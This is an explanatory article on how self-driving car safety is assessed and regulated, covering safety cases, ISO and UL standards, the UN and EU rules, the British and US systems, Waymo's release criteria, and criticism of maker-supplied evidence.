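Waymo did not need US federal approval to release the software that sent its cars past stopped school buses. It decided for itself that the release was safe enough, and federal law required it to report and repair the defect afterwards. In the European Union, an authority has to approve a driverless vehicle type before anyone can sell it. Under both systems the maker supplies most of the evidence, increasingly as a safety case, which is a structured argument in which stated evidence, such as test results, supports each claim about the car's safety.

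Technical standards describe how to produce that evidence. They are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory.

### Shrinking the unsafe scenarios

ISO 26262, an older standard, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault, as well as foreseeable misuse. It divides scenarios into four areas, shown here with examples from the cut-in.

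| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Area 1: a cut-in 40 m ahead, which the car handles well in simulation | Area 4: a cut-in by a lorry carrying a boat, which nobody has tested but the car would handle |
| Unsafe | Area 2: a cut-in 5 m ahead, which a search has shown to end in a crash | Area 3: a cut-in in heavy spray, which nobody has tested and in which the network would miss the other car |

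When a search finds a crash, that scenario moves from area 3 (unknown hazards) to area 2 (known hazards), and engineers then improve the system or narrow the ODD. If the improved car passes the same scenario, it moves to area 1. Retraining the network can later make the car fail that scenario again without anyone noticing.

Nobody can list the scenarios in area 3, but engineers can estimate how often the car will meet them. One way is the Good–Turing formula, which dates from a 1953 paper on counting animal species. If testers observe n random cut-ins and see f<sub>1</sub> kinds of dangerous situation exactly once, the chance that the next cut-in brings a new kind is about f<sub>1</sub>/n. With six such kinds in 200,000 cut-ins, the chance is 3 in 100,000, so a fleet that met a million cut-ins in its first month would come across about 30 new dangerous situations. Like the 3/n rule, the formula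 needs a random sample of traffic, not the results of a search.

Because area 3 never becomes empty, ISO 21448 requires the maker to set criteria for acceptable remaining risk and show that the car meets them. It also requires a process for monitoring the cars in the field. The standard allows makers to reduce a risk with a run-time monitor or a safety envelope, but does not require either.

### Standards for AI and for safety cases

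ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts this approach to AI components in road vehicles. It covers the choice of training data, the safety requirements for a network, testing, and measures during operation. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard, but must later revise, replace or withdraw it. ISO/PAS 8800 treats monitors and redundant components as design options, so it gives more support than ISO 21448 to checking a network at run time, but leaves the choice to the maker.

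UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It lists many topics for the safety case to address, graded from mandatory to recommended. It sets no pass mark for driving and prescribes no design. Koopman led the drafting, but the standard permits his doer-and-checker architecture without requiring it. Makers who rely on a checker have to argue that it works, while others need a different argument that their product is safe.

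UL 4600 also uses safety performance indicators to check the safety case against cars in service. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means a claim in the safety case may be false, even if nobody has been hurt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety case claims the network detects the other car late in at most one of 10,000 cut-ins. A fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter, with one cut-in every ten miles, would have about 56,000 cut-ins and five or six late detections a day. If a new software version tripled the number of late detections, engineers could see the change within a day or two. Crashes would reveal it much more slowly. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, if cut-ins caused one in 100 of them, this fleet would have one injury crash from a cut-in about every nine months with the old software and every three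 months with the new.

This indicator can miss failures because the car records a late detection only if it eventually detects the other vehicle. If the car never detects the vehicle, the failure goes unrecorded unless another sensor, a later review or a crash reveals it.

A European Commission paper for a UN working group tested two simple indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large study of human drivers, according to the list of new documents that accompanies GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

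According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. Both scores are high enough to help compare fleets, although the warning signs before a crash may differ between self-driving cars and human drivers.

### The UN regulation

In June 2026, the UN vehicle forum adopted the same technical rules in two forms because its members belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China and has no mutual recognition of approvals.

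Under the United Nations notice, members can still object to Regulation 185 until January 2027. Blocking it would take objections from more than one-fifth of them, which means at least 13 of the 62 members reported in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. More than half of the members voted in June, all in favour, so a block seems unlikely.

The regulation relies more on the maker's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, as a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained to the forum in March. The safety case must show that the car poses no unreasonable risk. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle software company AUTOCRYPT, the benchmark is to be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

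Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* gives the most detailed public account of the scenario testing requirements and quotes the regulation at length. Foretellix sells software for measuring scenario coverage, the degree to which tests represent the situations a car will meet. (This is different from a monitor's coverage, the share of crashes it prevents.) According to Foretellix, the maker must include normal driving, critical situations and system failures, choose scenarios that "provide reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and state the metrics and targets it used.

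Makers can interpret "reasonable" in many ways. Suppose a maker describes cut-ins with ten parameters and divides each into five bands. Testing every combination takes 5<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.8 million, scenarios. If the maker promises only to test every pair of bands from different parameters, a few dozen well-chosen scenarios can cover all 1,125 pairs. Both test programmes achieve 100% on their own metric, but the second leaves out most combinations of three conditions, such as a short gap, spray and a low sun. The assessor therefore has to judge the metric as well as the score.

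The passages Foretellix quotes include real-world driving as one of three sources of test evidence, along with simulation and track tests. Foretellix therefore goes too far when it also claims that under the regulation "miles driven is not evidence".

The January draft regulation requires makers to monitor their cars after release and report "critical and significant occurrences" to the authorities, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The cars must also record safety-relevant data.

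The fallback rules depend on whether the system relies on a person to take over. If it does and that person fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state, which the regulation calls a mitigated risk condition. A system without such a person must reach that state by itself. Both kinds of system need some run-time detection, because a car cannot start a fallback without recognising that it needs one. But AUTOCRYPT notes that the rules do not prescribe specific technologies. The network that drives the car could therefore also decide when to stop, and the regulation does not require the independent checker on which the argument for safety envelopes depends.

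### What the UN rules leave open

Several governments were already proposing changes to the regulation in autumn 2026. A British paper, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, points out that some of the regulation's requirements have no instructions for assessing them. Another asks what a car must do after it reaches the mitigated risk condition, which was the critical question after the Cruise collision in San Francisco. A third suggests considering rules for a car that does not receive the remote support it expects.

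Japan wants to examine end-to-end systems separately, because investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's decision or trace the cause of a crash. Its paper proposes a process for discussing possible requirements but no requirements yet.

The Netherlands suggests auditing how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and model changes, partly so that authorities don't have to re-approve every model update. This would suit makers who retrain constantly. But a good process can still produce a bad version, so the audit would need to check that the maker retests the network together with its monitor after each update.

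### European rules for streets and car parks

The EU already has binding rules. Its 2022 regulation, in the consolidated version on EUR-Lex, sets parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging makers' simulations. It also requires makers to have a safety management system and report data from cars in use. Authorities assess the evidence before approval, and the rules on cut-ins and minimal risk manoeuvres give them some fixed limits to check. As under the UN rules, makers must provide a fallback but can choose its design.

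Under this scheme, the EU lets a maker register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year. A fleet as large as the 3,871 Waymos in the June recall would take three years to register if all the cars were of one type. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited registrations possible for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, and added requirements for that use.

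The new requirements are stricter about collisions than the general rules. A parking system "shall avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles cutting in", crossing or standing in its path. This is more realistic at the system's 30 km/h speed limit than on a motorway. Ignoring any delay before braking, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 6 m from 30 km/h, compared with 33 m from 72 km/h. If the car detects damage or misuse, it must go directly to its safe stopped state.

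The tests place an object in eight kinds of position, including behind a curve and at the top and bottom of ramps. The maker specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system "is able to detect and react to". A system that cannot detect a crawling child could therefore pass with a larger dummy. The duty to avoid all collisions still applies. The approval authority also sets the pass criteria and can demand more scenarios, so a careful authority could close this gap.

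### Great Britain and the United States

The Automated Vehicles Act, which Parliament passed in May 2024, requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government must monitor how these vehicles perform on the road and can suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

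The Act leaves most technical requirements to later regulations and does not itself require a safety envelope. A car that may ask a person to take over must be able to respond safely if that person does not. In June 2025 the government planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and to start the full system in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, none of which tests how well an ADS drives. Federal regulators oversee the driving mainly after release. A 2021 standing order, which NHTSA amended in 2025, required companies to report certain crashes, the most serious within five days. A maker that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair the vehicles for free. States can add conditions, and California requires permits for driverless testing and service.

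This system can respond to failures that no regulator anticipated, but only after someone encounters them on the road. It does not require a scenario search, a run-time monitor or a particular fallback before release, although the absence of one could become evidence of a defect.

US support for the global regulation does not change this automatically. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start a national process for adopting such rules, but can decline by giving written reasons. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until July 2027. The proposed chapters include safety cases, remote assistance, construction zones and behaviour after a crash. A separate NHTSA rulemaking from March 2026 covers automated vehicles without manual controls.

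### How Waymo decides to release software

In 2025 Waymo published twelve criteria for deciding whether its driving system is ready. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says the company applies them before releasing safety-relevant software updates, moving into new areas or using new types of vehicle. The criteria cover whether the system meets its requirements, performs well in the intended place and use, and keeps known risks low. The company must also have monitoring in place to find new risks.

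Waymo combines numerical results with expert judgement because it believes no single measure can establish safety. A steering committee and a safety board then decide whether the remaining risk is within targets the company set beforehand. Waymo also uses the criteria in its broader safety case.

After release, Waymo compares the cars' performance with its predictions. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) had described the same principle, with monitoring used to check whether the cars meet the metrics that justified their approval. This is similar to UL 4600's use of indicators, and it means that later evidence can contradict a release decision.

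Waymo's release process did not stop the school-bus or flooding defects. The school-bus defect got through in 2025, the year Waymo said it was already using the criteria. The public does not know how many bad releases the criteria stopped, so these cases do not show that the criteria are useless. But outsiders cannot tell from the published description what result would have made the board refuse a release.

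### Who should judge the safety case?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, when they should be trying to show how it could be unsafe. A maker also has money at stake and chooses the tests, the metrics and often the acceptable level of risk.

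The best-known example is a British Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the maker, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards in its safety case "open" and 30% "unclassified". An outside company, QinetiQ, nevertheless signed off the work. The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

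Supporters of safety cases reply that fixed official tests would be worse on their own, because makers could tune their networks to any tests they knew about. Secret tests avoid that problem but provide little statistical evidence. By the 3/n rule, if a car passes 100 secret cut-in tests drawn at random from ordinary traffic, this shows only that it probably fails fewer than three in 100. The maker can run millions of simulations and knows the system's weak points, so any serious assessment needs the maker's evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the UN draft, also contrasts the safety case with reliance on a single performance metric.

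They also reply that the maker need not be the final judge. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN rules require an approval authority or a designated assessor, depending on the country, to review the safety case, and regulators audit the maker's scenario analysis. UL 4600 also requires independent assessment, although the assessor can work for the same company if sufficiently independent of the project. After the Nimrod review, it matters whether assessors look for failures themselves or only check that the document is complete.

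An authority could run its own search for dangerous scenarios in the maker's simulator, scoring them by a measure the maker did not choose. It could also ask the maker to plant a fault and see whether the maker's tests find it. Both would be cheaper than repeating the whole test programme, and neither would depend entirely on the maker's choice of evidence. But the authority would need engineers who understand the system, and it would still have to establish that the simulator represents the real car.

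Monitoring in service is another check on the maker's argument, but much of the data also comes from the maker. After the 2023 collision in San Francisco, Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and the company later paid penalties for the omission. The British Act makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it. That should deter deliberate concealment, but it does little when a company sincerely believes a weak safety case, as many of the people responsible for the Nimrod apparently did.
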